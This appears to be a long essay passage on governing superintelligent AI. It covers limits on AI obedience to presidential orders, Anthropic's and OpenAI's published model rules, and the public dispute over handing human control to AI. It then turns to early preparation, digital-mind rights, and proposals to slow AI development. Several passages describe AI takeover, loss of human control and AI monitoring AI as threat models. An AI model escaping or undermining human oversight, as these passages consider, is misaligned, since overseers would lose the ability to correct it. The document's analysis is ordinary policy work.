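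A president could also get around a limit by dividing a plan into small steps. If the limit is 10%, and each of 20 orders has a 5% chance of being unconstitutional, the AI will carry out all of them. If those chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one order is unconstitutional. To prevent this, the AI would need to judge the orders together and know about orders given to other systems.

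Human officers also differ from one another. If 1,000 officers receive a doubtful order and each has a 30% chance of refusing, about 300 will refuse, and the president will notice. A thousand copies of one AI will probably all obey or all refuse, so a badly chosen limit would lead all of them to make the same harmful mistake.

The steel case suggests a partial solution. Truman's government could hand back the mills it had seized, so an AI could reasonably carry out an order like that and undo it if a court ruled against the president. But it would refuse doubtful orders that nobody can undo, such as an order to fire on a crowd. Congress would still have to specify which court the AI obeys, how quickly the court must rule, and what the AI does if the president's lawyers claim that a ruling doesn't apply.

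### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The two companies' published rules mix these designs. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic generally prefers developing good values and judgement in the model to giving it lists of rules. For now, though, it wants Claude to put a higher priority on not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI. Claude may refuse a task it thinks is wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or escape to get its way. A few hard constraints apply whatever anyone tells it, including a ban on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control.

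Anthropic presents the mixture as insurance. If training fails to give Claude good values, people should still be able to correct it because it accepts oversight, and if training fails to make it accept oversight, its good values should limit the harm. The company also worries that a model trained only to conform would have no ethics to fall back on if it stopped conforming. Herd fears that an AI with a vague grasp of ethics might act on it instead of following instructions, so he would make following instructions clearly the main goal. Nobody yet knows which danger would be greater in a superintelligence, because the evidence so far comes from much weaker models.

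OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, is closer to the rule-bound design. OpenAI ranks its own fundamental rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on its models, then instructions from users. In the versions published in 2025, OpenAI told its models to pursue only goals that follow from those instructions. A model should keep the company's mission of benefiting humanity in mind when it interprets the rules, but it shouldn't set out to benefit humanity unless someone asks it to. It also shouldn't take it upon itself to enforce law or morality, for instance by reporting users to the authorities.

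Neither company's rules would settle a case like Truman's. OpenAI tells its models not to take illegal actions, but the dispute was over whether the seizure was illegal. Anthropic's hard constraints apply only when Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that an action breaks one of them. In less clear cases, Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts and other checks still apply to them, and whether they are acting openly. Truman announced the seizure publicly and gave way when the Court ruled, so he would do well on the last two questions. A secret order to ignore a court would do badly on all three.

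Anthropic also wrote in the constitution that giving AI irrevocable power over important matters calls for extreme caution, and that it wants to avoid granting such power for now wherever possible. By November 2026, a public dispute had begun over whether people at the company really held that view.

### The quarrel over handover

Some people openly defend handover. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. If such an AI were wiser and kinder than any government, overruling it would mostly leave people worse off. Teslo opposes handover and doubts that anyone could establish an AI's benevolence to that degree. She also asks what democracy would mean afterwards, and at what point most of humanity would have consented.

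People could also hand over control without deciding to. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* is a lecture by Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, who was giving his own views. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people assisted by AI. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a strong incentive to let the AI run it. When this happens throughout the economy, people lose control of it, and perhaps much of their political power too. They might still live very well if the machines valued them highly. Ball's "silent consensus" is the common but mostly unspoken expectation that human primacy will end this way.

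Ball wants people to stay in charge, an attitude he calls "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of the lecture, he argued that humans should keep control of civilisation because they built it. His remedies included clearer limits on AI systems, restricting information about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. The critic objects that this could create a government-run monopoly. The objection is serious because a trusted few with exclusive control of superintelligence could be at least as dangerous as the competition Ball wants to restrain.

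Mills (2026) wrote *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* for the news site Axios, which published it on 25 November. She reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and an old company slide containing the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson responded that Dario Amodei had often argued publicly for keeping people in control, and that the company trains Claude not to work against those who oversee it.

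The slide is weak evidence of company policy. According to Obsolete, a newsletter that is severely critical of the AI companies, the phrase appeared in brackets in a question that co-founder Jared Kaplan wrote about Anthropic's vision for the next 5, 10 or 15 years. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

Amodei replied the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always claimed it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, nobody should sacrifice self-determination for efficiency. He thinks this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI."

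Amodei distinguished governing from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks automating tasks can save many lives, but he sees reasons to limit AI's role in building its successors, to slow some uses so that workers can adapt, and to be cautious about alignment research done by AI that people can't fully trust. He added that rival chief executives repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with that criticism.

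The denial fits what Amodei has said in public before, and thezvi, who checked, found no clear exception. But according to the longer Axios report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), people familiar with discussions at Anthropic still said the belief that AI will take over decisions humans now make was common. Both accounts could be true, since employees may expect or even welcome something their chief executive opposes.

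The line between performing particular tasks and governing is also less clear than Amodei's examples suggest. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using criteria derived from human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Setting interest rates, awarding disability benefits and sentencing criminals can each look like a particular task that AI might do better. If a state automated such tasks one at a time, each for good reasons, it might hand over most of its government without ever voting on whether to do so.

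Rival executives had made their own statements before the Axios report. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that curing cancer in exchange for all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. The companies compete, and Anthropic had listed its shares a week before, so all three had commercial reasons to sound as if they were on humanity's side.

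Researchers at the companies have also rejected handover. thezvi reports that Jan Leike of Anthropic rejected what Ball describes, and that Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Barak's plan is to keep well-aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones, so that the misaligned ones are too weak to endanger the world. Barak says people will lose control on the current path. His plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, and according to thezvi he doesn't know a good way to set one.

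thezvi concludes that nobody has a stable alternative. Every proposal he knows of either ends in handover, would fall apart under pressure, or is at least as bad in some other way, and the only exception is not to build superintelligence at all. His point about pressure is convincing for any company acting alone, since Ball's managers would face it too. It is less convincing as a prediction of what governments could do together, and not building superintelligence would itself require rivals to agree and to verify that nobody was cheating. If they could manage that, they could perhaps also agree to keep humans in charge of certain decisions, though the second agreement would be harder to check, because an official who signs whatever the AI recommends looks much like one who decides.

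Very few of the people most likely to build superintelligence say publicly that they want it to govern. If their public positions are sincere, the deferral argument still needs premise 4. If thezvi is right that human control won't last, the outcome depends on the values of the AI that takes over, which someone will have chosen beforehand.

### Who chooses the values, and when

So far, companies have chosen their AI systems' values. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project once asked about 1,000 Americans to help rewrite Claude's principles, but the newsletter Obsolete objects that the company decides whether and how to use such advice. It argues that a truly democratic process would begin by asking whether to build the technology at all.

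Amodei has suggested that representative governments might one day have a say in Claude's constitution. He said in February 2026 that he wouldn't do this yet, because legislatures are slow. In September he told CBS that he favoured some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, which he called "the work of years". But he has also written that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If he is right about both timelines, the oversight will come too late unless governments start on it well before then or companies slow down.

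People could instead keep AI rule-bound for a time and choose values for a more independent AI later, when they understand more. Whether waiting is better depends heavily on the yearly risk of a catastrophe, such as a seizure of power or a great war. Suppose, for illustration, that people choosing an AI's values today would have a 70% chance of getting them right, and that another 20 years of debate, with help from rule-bound AI, would raise this to 90%. Waiting is then better if the chance of catastrophe over those 20 years is below about 22%, or roughly 1.25% a year. At 2% a year, people would have about a two-in-three chance of avoiding catastrophe, so waiting would turn out well only about 60% of the time. Handing over at once would then look better, despite a 30% chance of permanently giving a superintelligence the wrong values. Lowering the yearly risk, through treaties, audits and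 courts that an army's AI has to obey, gives people more time to make a choice that may be irreversible.

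## Whether early preparation would work

Even if leaving a problem to superintelligence is unsafe, working on it today may also fail. Treaties, audits and courts, for example, make people safer only if someone gets them working in time.

Suppose there are two problems, and solving either one in time is worth 100 units. The first is how to weigh the number of future people against their quality of life, which superintelligence has a 10% chance of settling and early work has a 1% chance. The second is how to detect engineered viruses, where superintelligence has an 80% chance and early work has a 20% chance. Early work adds something only if superintelligence would have failed, so it is worth 100 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9 units on the first problem and 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 units on the second. People should therefore work on virus detection first, even though it is much safer to leave for later.

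### Dickens's doubts about research

In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (November 2025, revised March 2026), Michael Dickens says he thinks most people who worry about post-alignment problems respond to them in the wrong way, by writing a research agenda and funding people to work through it. He expects this to fail if AI transforms the world within ten years. He says researchers can't tell how much progress they are making or how much work is left, and that people have made depressingly little progress on some similar philosophical problems in 300 years.

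There are also several problems to solve. Getting even one wrong could be catastrophic, and most research deals with only one. Dickens's incomplete list has eight. If each independently had an 80% chance of going well, all eight would go well about 17% of the time. Solving one completely would raise that to 21%, while a general measure that raised the chance for each to 85% would raise it to 27%. These numbers are only illustrative and the problems overlap, but they help explain why Dickens looks for ways to improve the odds on all of them together.

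One of the four he considers is meta-research, or studying which approach to take. His own essay is an example, and he thinks the value of such work falls quickly because people eventually have to pick a strategy and carry it out.

Another option is to pause the most advanced AI development until people know how to solve both alignment and the later problems. A global pause is hard to achieve, and a partial one may be worse than none. Dickens adds that people might not use a pause to work on post-alignment problems such as the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, because most people don't care much about either. Dickens criticizes the deferral argument, but makes a large concession to it in saying that an aligned superintelligence might do better than people would, even if nobody specifically told it to.

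Developers could also build roughly human-level AI, use it to work on the world's problems, and hold off on superintelligence until the philosophy is better understood. People would have to stop before an intelligence explosion, so Dickens thinks anyone who favours this plan should lay the groundwork for a pause now. Without a pause, they would have to solve everything after AI makes them far more productive but before it controls the future. He expects AI to be better at AI research than at philosophy, in which case the explosion would come before the philosophy is worked out.

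Finally, researchers could try to steer superintelligence towards solving these problems itself. Dickens knew of nobody working on this full-time. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the essay suggested that Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and started his own company, was working on it, because he has said he wants AI that cares about all sentient beings. Another reader doubted this, since the company hadn't published any alignment research. Companies would also have to adopt the results of such work, and they might refuse if that meant training models very differently.

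Dickens prefers a pause. He isn't sure that people can achieve one or that it would help, but he doubts the alternatives even more.

Some readers questioned whether the problems are as hard as he says. One thought most of them looked solvable, except moral error and the philosophical side of AI welfare. Getting AI systems to care about animals, for example, seemed to this reader mostly a matter of governance. Another pointed out that at least six companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists to work on these questions, and none has. A workforce that size might not settle population ethics, but it could probably work out in a few years how courts should hear claims on behalf of AI systems.

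Tax Geek, a commenter who researches inequality and the concentration of power, wants a global pause but doesn't know how to help bring one about. Tax Geek does have some idea how to help with inequality. This seems a good reason for some researchers to continue their work, since the best strategy for the world can be a poor use of one person's time. Tax Geek also thinks research makes the most difference when its authors consider who will read it and whether those readers have the power to do what it recommends.

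A third group thought the choice of strategy was unrealistic. One reader expected developers to go straight from human-level AI to superintelligence without pausing, which would rule out much of what Dickens discusses. Another, calebp, was more hopeful about pausing at human level. Such a pause would also reduce the danger of a takeover, because people would have much better evidence that they could control human-level AI than that they could control anything smarter.

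Dickens makes a strong case against expecting research to solve these problems within ten years, but a weaker one against work with smaller aims. People wrote useful laws on animal cruelty without first agreeing on a theory of animal minds, and an interim rule that prevents the worst outcomes can be valuable even if the underlying question stays open.

### Choosing what to prepare for

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a rule for choosing what to work on now:

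- problems that arise before superintelligence can help with them, such as new weapons of mass destruction and attempts to seize power;
- problems that people can still influence now but not later, such as the rights of digital minds;
- work that gets helpful superintelligence to people sooner, makes sure decision-makers use it, and gives access to as many people as possible without adding to other catastrophic risks.

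The rule is mostly about timing. A problem can arise early without anyone knowing how to help with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly deal with this by pointing out that much of the preparation has little downside if the intelligence explosion never happens. They compare waiting for certainty to shopping for home insurance once smoke is coming under the kitchen door. That is fair, but even a small effort is wasted if it achieves nothing, so each case also needs some account of what early work could achieve.

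The case for waiting is clearest for nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late in the intelligence explosion. A few experts would still be useful because nanotechnology could affect other problems. If a government thought its rival was close to a nanotechnological weapon, it might abandon a treaty on something else. Paying a few people to learn enough to judge whether that fear was justified would cost very little.

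Research is unlikely to establish within ten years which AI systems are conscious, but MacAskill and Moorhouse propose standards for digital minds that don't depend on the answer. Developers would have to make sure any digital mind that might be sentient could express its interests freely and accurately, refuse a task for good reasons, and say that it wanted to leave its situation. Legislators might also ban attempts to simulate a living person without that person's consent.

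Rights would need more careful drafting. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. But many rights that work for humans fail for someone a company can copy. If a digital worker asks to stop, the company could let it go and then start a copy saved the day before. The right to leave would not protect the worker unless the law also forbade restarting saved copies of workers who have objected.

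Early work could also do damage here. An AI system with property and legal standing has more to lose from a rebellion, but it has more lawful ways to gain power. Some rights could rule out techniques that researchers use to align AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore put research ahead of campaigning, and think even getting officials to notice the subject would be valuable. MacAskill told Wiblin that AI rights will probably become a mainstream issue within five years, although almost nobody takes them seriously now. If he's right, a small group with well-tested draft laws could have unusual influence once legislators start looking for proposals.

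It is less clear that work on space governance is urgent. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules that would take effect only after a specified event, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy growing to 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments would give up nothing today by agreeing to them. Their proposed limit on missions beyond the Solar System might get into a new treaty because few people care about it yet. There are also relatively few experts in space law to persuade.

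In March 2026, Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposed a think tank on space and AI. Companies in the industry apparently spend only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, so a modest budget could have a lot of influence. The paper's policy suggestions include close inspection of everything launched beyond orbit, and a ban on interstellar travel until 2100 or until people can govern it well. But Forethought is much less confident about space than about its other proposals, because space may become important only late in the intelligence explosion.

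Early preparation also faces a political obstacle. SpaceX could give the US about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, according to a podcast that Forethought published in November 2026. The US could then inspect nearly every launch under its own law, without a treaty, but it would have much less reason to accept limits that other countries proposed. Persuading American officials may therefore matter more than persuading the UN, and it would be easier before the US lead is that large.

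Work on public reasoning can be useful before superintelligence exists, because people are already using AI to persuade each other. Forethought wants someone to build a system that collects a public figure's past claims, predictions and promises, compares them with what happened, and publishes a reliability score. It could begin with well-known pundits. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing incentives, since a minister who knows that software will check every claim has a reason to be more careful. The builders could fund it by selling investors assessments of companies' statements.

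Dickens's complaint that researchers can't measure their progress mostly doesn't apply here, because they can check whether forecasts come true. Trust is the harder problem, because politicians with bad scores will call the system biased. Its builders would need a long record of treating all sides alike, so they would have to start well before a crisis.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to agree in advance on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, because a series of modest advances may never seem like an emergency. Their example is AI automating 50% of the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's claim that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026 uses a different measure, but it suggests there isn't much time left to agree.

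### Getting good AI help sooner

The last part of the rule is where individuals can do the most without anyone's permission. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that companies will build most valuable AI tools fairly soon after they become feasible, so nobody is likely to bring one forward by decades. They think extra effort might bring an obviously profitable tool forward by a few weeks or months, and one that customers won't pay much for, or that few people have thought of, by many months or even years.

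Speeding up a defence by a few months is enough if it then arrives before the threat. Suppose AI that can design a new virus appears in June, and AI that can spot an outbreak early enough to contain it appears in September. If a health agency spends the previous year preparing the data that the detection system needs, and this gets the system working four months sooner, the defence is ready in May.

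Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest working on each of the main things a tool needs. One is data, including automated ways to score a model's performance. People who want AI to warn leaders about serious mistakes could start by collecting examples of such mistakes. Another is scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it apply its abilities to a particular task. A third is computing power, which company heads and governments will increasingly have to divide between competing uses. The remaining obstacles, such as an awkward interface or an institution that doesn't trust the product, may have little to do with AI.

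Anybody can do most of the work of speeding up useful tools alone, whereas delaying a dangerous tool often requires a consensus. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore think that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on this work, and that the right share could later be more than half. They admit that coordination software could help a small clique hold on to power, and that better ways of making commitments could make extortion easier.

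The most ambitious proposal on Forethought's list is to automate "macrostrategy", or big-picture reasoning about problems like how to design institutions for digital beings. Forethought thinks work now might make AI good at this three to six months earlier, which could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion. Preparation would include building tests, training people to manage AI researchers, and getting companies to promise computing power and early access to new models. Whoever runs the project should be willing to spend far more than $100 million on running the AI when the time comes.

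A dataset by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, cited by Forethought, partly answers Dickens's objection that nobody can train AI to do philosophy because nobody can grade the results. It contains thoughtful people's ratings of conceptual arguments. Forethought estimates that developers would need dozens of times as many ratings to make much difference to training, and suggests recruiting philosophy graduate students to supply some of them. Ratings like these could teach a model to recognise a bad argument, or to stop avoiding a conclusion merely because it is taboo. They would help much less with arguments too good for the raters to judge, which are the ones Dickens thinks people need. But a model that reasons as well as a good graduate student, thousands of times over, would still greatly help someone drafting a law on digital minds.

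### Slowing AI down to gain time

If people can't prepare fast enough, they could try to delay the intelligence explosion or slow it down. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe ways of slowing it. The leading country could build a large enough lead to slow down safely at the most dangerous time, perhaps by promising to share the benefits with other countries. Governments could require safety tests before companies release a model, but they would probably have to agree on this internationally, because otherwise the rule would favour countries that didn't adopt it.

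The third way is to start earlier. If researchers find the easy improvements to AI algorithms now, fewer will remain when AI takes over the research, and the explosion will be less steep. This might give people longer to use good AI advice, but less time to prepare before the explosion begins. It makes sense only if we expect people to learn more from living with powerful AI than from preparing for it.

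In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors proposed a much longer delay in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Their "Plan A", which they recommend but don't predict, has the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the two countries would verify each other's slowdown, companies in several countries would advance gradually, and AI companies would be open about everything except their model weights. Kokotajlo told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare. He also thinks it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

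Dario Amodei asked for much less in September 2026, an extra year or two. He had earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. A year or two is not long for such slow institutions. It would be enough for companies to improve their security, which Christiano thinks would take six to twelve months, and for many officials to learn what they need to know. The experts in Geneva have that long just to recommend what to do about autonomous weapons. A new treaty on space would almost certainly take longer.

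The researchers who build AI could push for a slowdown even if governments did not. They have influence because companies can't easily replace them, but they will lose most of it once AI can do their jobs. Forethought proposes a coalition whose members would refuse to work for any company or government that crossed certain red lines, for instance by building AI that would help with a blatant seizure of power. The members could add a red line for reckless speed, although it would be harder to agree on where to draw it.

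The most obvious objection to slowing down is that people would have to wait for the benefits. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten complained that slowing down would delay valuable innovations and hold back the best tool for dealing with other dangers. About 60 million people die each year. If aligned superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or 0.375% of the world's 8 billion people. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay is therefore worth it if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.375 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 3.75 points.

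Someone who shares Christiano's view that the chance of takeover is close to 50% could easily believe that ten years of work would achieve that. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5%, the bottom of David Dalrymple's range, would need to think the delay removed three-quarters of that risk, and might reasonably accept Amodei's year or two and reject Plan A. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting. Plan A would also have a smaller downside than this calculation implies, because AI below the level of superintelligence would keep improving medicine in the meantime. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues weren't exactly against growth, but that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy it.

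A slowdown could also break down. In a discussion of Plan A after AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that limits on giant data centres wouldn't help if a researcher discovered and published an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish. Kokotajlo replied that this might help but would probably make it harder for the public to judge how safe AI systems were. Someone else asked what would happen if the US and China both had such an algorithm, since each could run it without the other knowing.

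A breakdown of the agreement may become more dangerous with time. Another commenter noted that Plan A would hold back algorithms while letting computing power increase, so an unexpected breakthrough would have a bigger effect. If the computing power available for running AI kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse measured in early 2025, it would increase about 9,500-fold in ten years. A government that broke the agreement then could run far more AI researchers than it could have run in 2030 without a slowdown. A long slowdown therefore probably needs limits on hardware as well.

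Even if the agreement holds, people may waste the time. This is a problem for Dickens, who would pause until people know how to solve alignment and the problems that come after it. If philosophers have made so little progress in 300 years, such a pause might never end. He expects no meaningful progress in a decade, so ten extra years of ordinary research might not help. The case for slowing down is much stronger if people would use the extra years differently.

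Kokotajlo and another commenter on Plan A disagreed about how to use the time before superintelligence. The commenter wanted to make people more intelligent, and thought that wiser people could then decide what to do about it. Kokotajlo thought this might help, but that raising the intelligence of the whole population within 30 years was almost impossible. He also worried that a few enhanced people might race to build superintelligence even faster. His other examples of what could leave the world better prepared included better public reasoning, reliable lie detectors that anyone could inspect, and ways to monitor dangerous activity without invading people's privacy.

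People could start on his suggestions before any slowdown, and early AI systems could help. Inspectors could practise on data centres that both countries consider harmless, and courts could hear test cases about digital minds. AI advisers could build public records of their forecasts while mistakes still do little harm. Governments would need to agree at the start on which of these tasks they must finish before AI development speeds up again. If they don't, the companies and countries most impatient to speed up will press them to declare the preparations complete.
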